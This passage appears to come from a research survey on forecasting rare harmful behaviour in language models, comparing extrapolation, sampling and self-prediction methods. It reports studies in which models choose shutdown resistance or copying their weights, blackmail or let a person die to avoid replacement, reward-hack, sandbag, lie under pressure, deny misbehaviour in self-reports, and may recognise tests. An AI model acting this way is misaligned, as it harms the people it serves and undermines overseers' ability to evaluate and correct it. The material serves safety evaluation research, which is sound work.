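An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most forecasts are therefore roughly right, but some are too far off to be useful, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones. Larger evaluations reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

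Most of these results use a proxy for harmful behaviour. To save computation, the team measured the model's probability of producing one particular sentence containing the information. Paraphrases did not count, so the probabilities were tiny, and a forecast could be wrong by a large factor even when the predicted and actual probabilities were both negligible. For behaviour frequency, the team used the probability of a single key term within that sentence.

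A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key term anywhere. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47, a factor of 3, for a forecast that assumed deployment would contain nothing worse than the evaluation. When the worst query's risk passed 50% in deployment but not in the evaluation, the forecast had also passed 50% three times out of four, though that figure does not account for false alarms. The errors of 0.17 and 0.47 are not comparable with the 1.7 above, because probabilities that are already high have little room to rise.

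The team also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt 100,000 times and forecast the highest probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the misaligned option. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the log-normal fit. When no prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above 50%, their error was 14 points, against 18 for the log-normal fit, so their advantage was smaller where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match how it responds to open-ended prompts.

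### What can bend the line

The ten highest scores from 1,000 queries span only a factor of ten in rarity, but the forecast may extend the line by another factor of 100. Chance errors in the scores grow as the line is extended. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 query had by chance scored 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would have risen from 0.13 to 0.29.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method tends to forecast too high even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores might belong to a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 query, but the method always treats it as about 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, this understates the query's rarity on average, so scores seem to climb faster than they do. That fits the results for Claude, where only 34% of the forecasts were too low.

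The more dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line was then fitted only to ordinary prompts and badly underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in deployment. Better curve fitting cannot solve this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

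The same failure appeared with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability, for any prompt in a larger deployment set, that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues had generated each set of queries from a single template. Real prompts are more varied, which may be why their tail was harder to extrapolate.

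Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test cases where the distributions differ. The results of Angell and colleagues suggest that even a change in wording matters. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. An evaluation could therefore cover the right subjects and still miss the wording that leads to harmful answers.

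Checking the shape of the tail requires far more than ten points. Luca Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of one small model's responses with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the tail shapes estimated from the 100 most toxic responses in each condition differed by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 extreme values per condition. After a transformation that removed the distortion caused by scores bunching near 1, the tails of four models were close to the Gumbel type or slightly lighter. This gives mild support to the straight line, but the study measured toxicity scores for single responses rather than elicitation probabilities.

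Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores on a large set of prompts fall near the line fitted to a small set. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by about 1.8. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for instance if the model misbehaves later in its response instead.

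### Oversampling risky situations and reweighting

If a forecaster knows which situations are risky, extrapolation may not be necessary. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky and the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 of them, while in the other 99% it occurs once in a million. The true prevalence is

0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 11 per million

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one case, which is too few for a useful estimate. In stratified sampling, the forecaster divides the conversations into groups and chooses how many to test from each, in this case 50,000.

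| | Share of real use | Conversations tested | Expected cases | Likely finding | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 50,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.01 × 50/50,000 = 10 per million |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 0 |

The raw failure rate is 500 per million, about 45 times the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives 10 per million, which is close to the true rate. The relative sampling error in the risky group is about 14%, compared with about 95% for the random sample.

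However, the ordinary group could still contain a large undetected risk. Finding no cases in 50,000 conversations still allows a rate of up to about 60 per million, several times the whole estimate. A single case in that group would add 20 per million and triple the forecast. The method works well only if the group the forecaster chose for extra tests contains nearly all the risk.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation but haven't tested it. They say it would still miss failures caused by a new capability that old conversations don't bring out.

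Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to the responses to a single query. They alter the target's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights.

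Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities needed for an extreme-value forecast. Angell and colleagues estimated them for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used these estimates to accurately forecast the worst-query risk among the rest. The test was easy because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

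The altered model has a version of the ordinary-group problem. If it rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, that failure gets an enormous weight when it finally appears, and the estimate becomes unstable (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to identify partial responses that seem likely to end in failure, and periodically shift computation towards them.

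Schwarzer and Niekum object that oversampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous even in a test. The danger is small when the failure is text that nobody will read, but much greater when an agent has access to real systems. Extrapolation needs only near misses, but so far it has worked best on short outputs whose probability is easy to compute. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer depends on which reasoning it samples, so a forecaster has to generate many complete responses to each query. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations to save computation, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave tests at frontier scale to future work. The accuracy figures for both methods are therefore little evidence of how well they would work on the long, tool-using tasks that the leading models of 2026 carry out.

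## Self-reports against outside predictors on nine behaviours

In most studies, researchers test one or two forecasting methods on behaviours they chose themselves, which makes it hard to tell which method is best. The broadest direct comparison is a September 2026 preprint by Blandfort and Pawar. They measured how twelve models behaved on nine tests and scored fifteen methods against the same measurements.

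Six of the twelve are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six come from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning effort.

### Several forecasts of one rate

The sycophancy test, which measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer under pushback, shows how the comparison works. It uses 57 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, with 20 questions per subject. The methods differ in what the forecaster knows and whom the question is about:

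- For a self-report, the model reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
- For a forecast from history, the model also sees its own measured rates in other subjects.
- For a forecast from the exact items, the model sees each question together with the user's objection and predicts its own response. The average over the subject's questions is the forecast.
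- The generic-agent question gives the same information but asks what capable AI agents in general would do.
- The cross-model mean uses only the other models' measured rates in that subject.

Llama 3.3 70B gave 0% for every subject in its self-report, which counts as a correlation of zero. Its forecasts from the exact items had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the cross-model mean.

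A single correlation like these is weak evidence, because the scored part of this test has only 23 subjects. With that many, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.2. In the two tests with only seven conditions, chance typically moves it by about 0.4. The main results are therefore averages over the 93 combinations of model and test that were reliable enough to score.

Blandfort and Pawar split eight of the nine tests into two parts. They used the first part to choose each method's settings, looking only at the six smaller models, then wrote down what they expected to find and scored the second part once. The ninth test, agentic misalignment, had no tuning part. Of their thirteen written predictions, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

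### How the methods scored

The table gives average correlations with measured behaviour and, for methods that forecast a rate directly, the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report from a description | 0.04 | 25 |
| Generic-agent question from a description | 0.16 | 27 |
| Model picks the situation in which it is likelier to act | 0.22 | |
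| Self-prediction from the model's own history | 0.19 | |
| Another model reading the same history | 0.28 | |
| Self-prediction from the exact items | 0.24 | 23 |
| Generic-agent question with the exact items | 0.28 | 24 |
| Mean of other models' self-predictions from the exact items | 0.35 | 22 |
| Running the model on invented scenarios | 0.14 | 20 |
| Cross-model mean | 0.53 | 18 |

The cross-model mean did best on both scores. For the typical combination of model and test, it reached 69% of the noise ceiling, compared with 27% for self-prediction from the exact items. Its predictions were still off by 18 points on average, so it is less good at estimating how common a behaviour is than at showing where it is more common.

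Self-reports failed partly because many of them were flat denials. On PropensityBench, which tempts an agent to use a forbidden tool, every model answered 0% in every condition. Repeated questions gave nearly the same forecasts, so random variation in the answers can't explain the failure. To check for deliberate misreporting, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which they showed a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour left out. The difference between the two counts gives a rate for that behaviour without requiring the model to admit to it. On four tests with the smaller models, these rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar concede that such techniques can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

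Telling the models how the test measures the behaviour did not help either. The improvement came from seeing the test items. On short tests, a developer who has the items can run the model on them instead of asking it to predict its behaviour, so the score of 0.24 mainly shows how well self-reports can work under favourable conditions.

In the comparison using history, Blandfort and Pawar used Claude Sonnet 4 as the outside reader and told it which model it was profiling. Its advantage over the targets was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19), but it may just be better than a small model at finding patterns in a list of rates. To check this, they had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six, on five tests. The models scored 0.24 when reading their own history and 0.25 when reading another model's. The useful information was in the record, and having produced the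 behaviour did not help a model interpret it.

### How much there was to know about each model

Blandfort and Pawar use two correlations to estimate how much a model's self-knowledge could add to the cross-model mean. The first, *r*, is between the cross-model mean and the target's measured rates. The second, the noise ceiling *c*, is between the target's true and measured rates.

Sampling noise in the measurements lowers every forecast's correlation by the factor *c*. Dividing by *c* undoes this, so the cross-model mean's correlation with the true rates is about *r*/*c*. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains. The cross-model mean therefore explains (*r*/*c*)² of the real differences between conditions, which leaves

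model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, then *r*/*c* is 0.75. The cross-model mean explains 56% of the real variation, and the model-specific share is 44%.

The share is about 0.04 for correct answers on MMLU, because the same subjects tend to be hard for different models. It is about 0.10 for reward hacking, in which the model picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam gives more points for it. It is about 0.97 on a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent makes bookings that its policy forbids. At that share, *r*/*c* can be no more than about 0.17, so the cross-model mean must fail.

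| What the test measures | Cross-model mean | Self-prediction, exact items | Generic-agent question, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on an exam | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Correct answers on an exam | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Airline agent handing a customer to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
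| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Airline agent breaking booking policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The 0.97 figure is imprecise. It comes from seven conditions per model, and on the tuning part of the same test the cross-model mean had a correlation of 0.32. The share is also only an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, because it includes every stable difference between a model and this group's average, even differences the model might have no way to report.

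Self-prediction also did poorly on the airline policy test, although there was plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict. But the model saw only the opening of a conversation in which it might take 40 steps, so the low score may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange. The demographic bias test is better evidence because each item is a single question that the model sees in full, and the model-specific share is about 0.76. Asking models about themselves and asking about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

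### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The average of other models' self-predictions predicted a target model's behaviour better than the target's own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison favours the other models, because averaging many answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer test scores each model's answers separately against the behaviour of every model. If a model's answers draw on self-knowledge, they should match its own behaviour more closely than any other model's.

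Self-predictions from the exact items tracked the model's own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models, with average correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 when constant forecasts were left out. On the tuning data, the advantage looked substantial for two tests, forbidden tools (0.21) and correct answers (0.17). On the held-back data, it was −0.11 and 0.03. This was one of the three failed predictions, and without the held-back data, the advantage would have looked like evidence of self-knowledge.

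The generic-agent question still described the situation as happening to "you", so a model might have imagined itself there and reported the result as what agents in general would do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and repeated the comparison with the smaller models. Changing the subject of the final question then made a difference of only 0.01, both for descriptions and for exact items.

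The two questions produce different forecasts, though. In the original wording with exact items, the forecasts correlated at only 0.43 across conditions. A model asked about itself more often stated a policy, such as never doing the thing, while a model asked the generic question more often estimated a frequency. If the self-directed question added self-knowledge, the gap between a model's two answers should track how its behaviour differs from the cross-model mean. Blandfort and Pawar found no such relationship. Asking about "you" also shifts the forecast in a flattering direction.

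### What self-prediction adds to the cross-model mean

A weak forecast can still be useful if it contains information that a stronger one lacks. A partial correlation measures this by removing whatever the forecast and the behaviour each share with the cross-model mean. If *f* is the forecast, *y* the measured behaviour and *m* the cross-model mean, then

partial correlation = [*r*(*f*,*y*) − *r*(*f*,*m*) × *r*(*m*,*y*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*f*,*m*)²] × [1 − *r*(*m*,*y*)²]}

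Suppose a self-prediction correlates at 0.37 with behaviour and at 0.40 with the cross-model mean, which itself correlates at 0.67 with behaviour. The information that the self-prediction shares with the mean accounts for 0.40 × 0.67 = 0.27 of the 0.37, and the partial correlation between self-prediction and behaviour, controlling for the mean, is about 0.15.

Self-reports based on a description added nothing detectable (partial correlation 0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14). Self-predictions based on the exact items added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly on the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy.

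Even this small contribution isn't necessarily self-knowledge. A model may detect something in an exam question that makes any model likely to give in, and the cross-model mean may not reflect it because the other models happened to behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar also trained a weighted combination of the two forecasts, which mostly performed like the better one on each test. The clearest gain on the tuning data was for demographic bias, where the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.53, a small improvement for the extra questions.

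### Frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar compared the self-reports of frontier models and smaller models on four tests. They excluded the agentic tests because some frontier models almost never misbehaved on them, which left no differences to predict. Frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the comparison gives no clear evidence that more capable models predict their own behaviour better.

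This is only weak evidence that scale makes no difference. The interval includes an improvement of 0.17, which would be several times the average self-report score of 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim, if the data allowed it, that any advantage was smaller than 0.05, but could not. Across all twelve entries, the correlation between a model's MMLU accuracy and the quality of its self-reports was 0.48 (p ≈ 0.12), so a larger group of models might show a trend.

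The improvements that did appear extended beyond self-prediction. Across all the usable tests, the frontier models' self-predictions from exact items scored 0.21 with reasoning off and 0.33 with it on. Their answers to the generic-agent question improved more, from 0.17 to 0.34. Reasoning seems to have helped them work out what an AI model would do with an item, whichever model the question was about.

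### Why invented scenarios did poorly

Running the model on invented scenarios scored only 0.14, although it was the most expensive method in the study. GPT-5.5 wrote 25 short scripts for each condition from an abstract description, the target played each one twice, and another model judged whether the target had shown the behaviour. By contrast, Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations and correctly forecast most of the large changes in disallowed content.

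The results differ partly because the two studies scored different things. Williams and colleagues forecast rates for different behaviours, some over a hundred times as common as others, whereas Blandfort and Pawar ranked situations within one behaviour. The invented scenarios had the second-lowest absolute error of the methods in the table, at 20 points. They gave a rough idea of the rate but didn't show which conditions were worse. With 50 runs per condition, chance alone moves a 30% rate by about 6 points, which can obscure small differences.

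The other reason is that an invented scenario may leave out whatever causes the behaviour. A script written from a description includes only what its writer thought was relevant, so it may lack the user's wording and the earlier mistakes or pressure that a real conversation contains. For exam questions, the description might name the subject, but accuracy depends on how hard those particular 20 questions are. The scenarios' correlation with exam accuracy was 0.01.

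Showing the writer real test items didn't fix this. It helped on the tuning data, but the average on the held-back data was 0.11, another failed prediction. In one scenario, an AI agent can let a person die to avoid being replaced or to pursue its goal. Some models let the person die in up to 85% of the original runs but behaved well in nearly every imitation. The imitations had the original's format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely included the combination of circumstances that led to the harmful choice.

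The scripts written without the originals, which reduced each situation to the decision itself, did better on that test. Their correlation was 0.56, against 0.30 for the cross-model mean and 0.27 for the imitations. Seven model entries had enough variation to score. Invented scenarios can beat every other method in the study when they capture the right decision, but a developer would need some real measurements to know whether they did.

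Evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain the low average, because the benchmarks are also recognizable as tests. Neither study ran both kinds of simulation on the same behaviour, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from real context.

### Where stated preferences do predict conduct

Blandfort and Pawar also asked models how often they would put one value ahead of another, such as honesty ahead of helpfulness, and used the answers as forecasts. The correlation between these forecasts and the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Other researchers have found far stronger links between what models say they prefer and what they do.

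The clearest case is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The study asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to, without being told to act on their preferences. The rankings from the two sets of answers had Spearman rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about the entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

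This is a very good forecast, but choosing the entity one prefers and choosing the one a user should support call for much the same judgment. When asked for advice, the models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

The link weakened as the task moved away from giving an opinion. Slama and colleagues next told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. On longer tasks with tools, they found no effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They note that they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model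 deliberately underperforms.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in strategic games. Models favoured their own payoff more, and showed less concern for others and the environment, than their answers to preference questions had suggested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the newest frontier ones.

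This does not contradict the results on the nine tests, because Slama and colleagues asked a different question. They tested whether a model's statements match its own conduct, but not whether another model's statements would match it equally well. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes preferences that were coherent within each model but also generally similar across models. If the same is true of donations, a developer could forecast one model's advice by asking another. The forecast would be no less accurate, but its accuracy would come from shared opinions rather than from self-knowledge.

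### How the form of the question changes the gap

How far a model's statements differ from its behaviour depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They varied whether a model had to choose one side or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

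When the models had to choose every time, the agreement between their stated and revealed rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about stated values raised it substantially, from a Spearman correlation of about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking then reflects only comparisons in which the model expressed a preference, without the noise from forced answers to questions on which it has no firm view.

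When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. They answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that too few choices remained for a stable ranking. A correlation of 0.7 therefore applies to situations where the model has to pick a side. Users rarely require this, so a developer who uses stated values to forecast ordinary conversations could easily overestimate how accurate the forecasts will be.

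The protocol also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Among 16 models, agreement rose with capability when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02), but not under the other two arrangements. One positive result out of three is weak evidence that agreement improves with scale. Giving a model its own stated ranking as an instruction didn't reliably improve agreement either, and made it worse for the Claude models.

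Blandfort and Pawar found a smaller effect of question form. Self-reports scored 0.22 when the model was asked which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour, and 0.04 when it was asked for a rate. A model that answers 0% whenever it is asked for a rate must still pick one of the two situations in a comparison.

### Limits of the comparison

The low self-prediction scores come from models as their developers released them, tested at low or no reasoning effort. They don't cover models trained to predict their own short answers, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues, or frontier models given a long time to think about their own behaviour.

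The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Blandfort and Pawar calculate them by resampling model-test pairs as if they were independent, but all the models on a test face the same conditions, and the two versions of each frontier model share weights. A chance feature of one test can therefore affect a dozen results at once. The error matters most for small differences, such as 0.24 against 0.28, and much less for the gap between self-reports and the cross-model mean.

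All nine tests are public, so the models may have seen the test items or descriptions of them in training. That should make self-prediction easier, which strengthens the negative result. It may also make models behave more alike, so that the cross-model mean predicts better than it would on unfamiliar material. The study also could not detect evaluation awareness. A frontier model that never misbehaves on a test may have recognized that it was being tested, in which case its results would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

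The tests also measure behaviours common enough to vary visibly over tens of trials per condition, so the scores don't show how well these methods would forecast something that happens a few times in 100,000 responses. If nobody has run a long or dangerous task, there are no measurements of other models to average. The only methods left from this comparison are asking a model what it would do and running it on an imitation of the task.

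## Whether a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack

When nobody has run a task, a model's prediction of its own behaviour is better than any other capable model's prediction only if the model has information about itself that others lack. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows whether she is hungry without observing her own behaviour. A language model would have privileged access if it could use information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data could not.

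The usual argument that a model has such access starts from cross-prediction, in which one model learns to predict another. Binder and colleagues trained two models on the same records of short answers from one of them, the target, and the target predicted its new answers better than the other model did. Since the records were the same, the extra accuracy seems to come from something only the target has. But the two models also differ in the rest of their training data, their tendencies and the answers they produce most readily, and any of these differences could favour the target without giving it hidden information.

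Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute whatever the model computes, so in principle they can learn any fact about it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore count a process as introspection if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less. This definition suits forecasting, because a developer gains from self-prediction only where using the same computation on another model, or on running a copy, would give a worse forecast.

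### A model resembles itself most

Suppose a model is asked to predict how various models would answer a question, and it always predicts the answer it would give. Its predictions will fit its own behaviour best, a closely related model's nearly as well, and an unrelated model's worst. The model will therefore seem to have self-knowledge, even though it has not inspected itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference between sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here" in two ways:

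- The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences.
- For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the log-probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

If a model can access its own knowledge of grammar, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The models tested included seed variants, which are copies of a model trained from different random starting numbers.

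A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models in its family or versions of it trained from different random seeds. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models, where the correlation was about 0.03 lower. The more closely two models' probabilities agreed, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After the researchers controlled for this similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. The result was the same when models chose between possible next words in Wikipedia text, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

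This is weaker evidence about trained models, because none of the 21 had been trained to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no self-advantage before training. In the grammar test, the correlation between the prompted and direct measures never exceeded 0.25, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Song and colleagues concede that larger, closed models might do better.

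One objection to Binder and colleagues' result is that training two models on the same records of a target's behaviour does not make them equally similar to the target. This seems right, and it also applies to the experiment in which GPT-4o's forecasts changed along with its behaviour, because the forecaster and the target were still the same model after the change. A direct test would repeat the cross-prediction experiment with an outsider that differs from the target only in its random training seed.

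In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey thinks that models model themselves better than they model others because each has access to its own learned abstractions. This is a kind of privileged access that doesn't require a model to inspect its own processing. Lindsey would call it self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. For a forecaster, the name matters less than whether other models share those abstractions. If a model that differs from the target only in its random seed could predict the target equally well, the target's knowledge of itself would be real but not exclusive to it.

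### Judging one's own temperature

A model's sampling temperature seems a good test of self-knowledge because the experimenter knows its true value. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), found that Gemini usually denied having a temperature when they asked it for an estimate. They then had it write a short sentence and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had helped cause the report.

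A model can correctly report a fact about itself using only evidence that outsiders also have. Song, Lederman and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second test, models judging their own sentences were no more accurate than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

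The failure is not surprising, since the sampler applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, and the model can detect it only from the text. The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the control. It shows that a model's report can be correct and caused by what it describes, yet give a developer no information that another model couldn't provide.

### Cues in the input

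Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel apply a similar control to reports about internal activations in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. One experiment they re-examine, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), used short statements, some of which describe unethical acts, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". It had three steps:

1. Run a model on the statements and train a probe to tell from its activations which ones are unethical.
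2. Sort the statements into two groups, according to how strongly the model's activations point in the direction that the probe has found.
3. Show the model some statements with their group labels, then ask it to label new ones.

The models did much better than chance, which suggested that they could monitor their own activations. But a model could also label the new statements from the text alone, by detecting that most statements in one group are unethical.

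To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it found an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. The model's internal state still determined each statement's group, so a model that could read that state could in principle learn the task. But it could no longer infer the group from the statement's meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the score for always giving the more common label, in the Llama model from the original experiment and in two others.

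Another experiment compared a model's predictions about itself with those of classifiers that could see only the input. The model reads a false statement, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and predicts which of three groups the statement falls into, based on how strongly the model's activations favour its own knowledge or the false statement. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% and 42% of the time on two versions of the task. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time. Such a classifier is effectively an assessor, and a developer who can build one gains nothing from the self-report.

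The relabelling control uses an arbitrary direction, which may play no part in the model's behaviour. A model that fails to report that direction may still be able to report states that do affect what it does.

Another of Lindsey's experiments was designed so that the model could not rely on cues in the input. He added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, directly to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues suspect that such models detect only that something is unusual. When the researchers used the prompt alone to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported an injection, but the researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. Even if models can detect injections,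 noticing a disturbance in their present state is a different task from forecasting what they will do in a new situation.

### Agreement between models can hide an advantage

The controls so far remove false signs of self-knowledge. A comparison can also miss real self-knowledge if the target and the outsider usually behave alike. Suppose two models are either both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. An observer who knew which questions the second model gets right could correctly predict whether the first model is right 80% of the time, without knowing anything specific to the first model.

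In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that other models' activations lack. They used three models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether its answer would be correct. One probe read that model's own activations as it processed the question, and others read the activations of a different model processing the same question.

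On the full sets of questions, probes using the target's own activations had little or no advantage over outside probes. The outside probes did as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. But the models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so an outside probe could predict the target's success largely by predicting the other model's.

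The researchers then scored the probes only on questions where the target and the other model had opposite results. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. On factual questions, the target's activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

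The advantage on factual questions grew in the later layers, which fits with the model retrieving facts from memory. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its own training, whereas another model can judge how hard a calculation is.

Selecting only questions on which the models differ puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because the target fails on these questions whenever the other model succeeds, so signs that the other model will succeed lead to wrong predictions about the target. This may inflate the 5% advantage, although the same selection produced no advantage on mathematics. The benefit to a developer would be small in any case, since it applies only to the fifth of factual questions on which the models differ, and it requires access to the target's activations. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether a model can state this information in words.

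### Explanations as an aid to prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an outsider predict its next. A model might read a patient's details, predict heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and predicts what the first model will say, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure the benefit as

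normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed.

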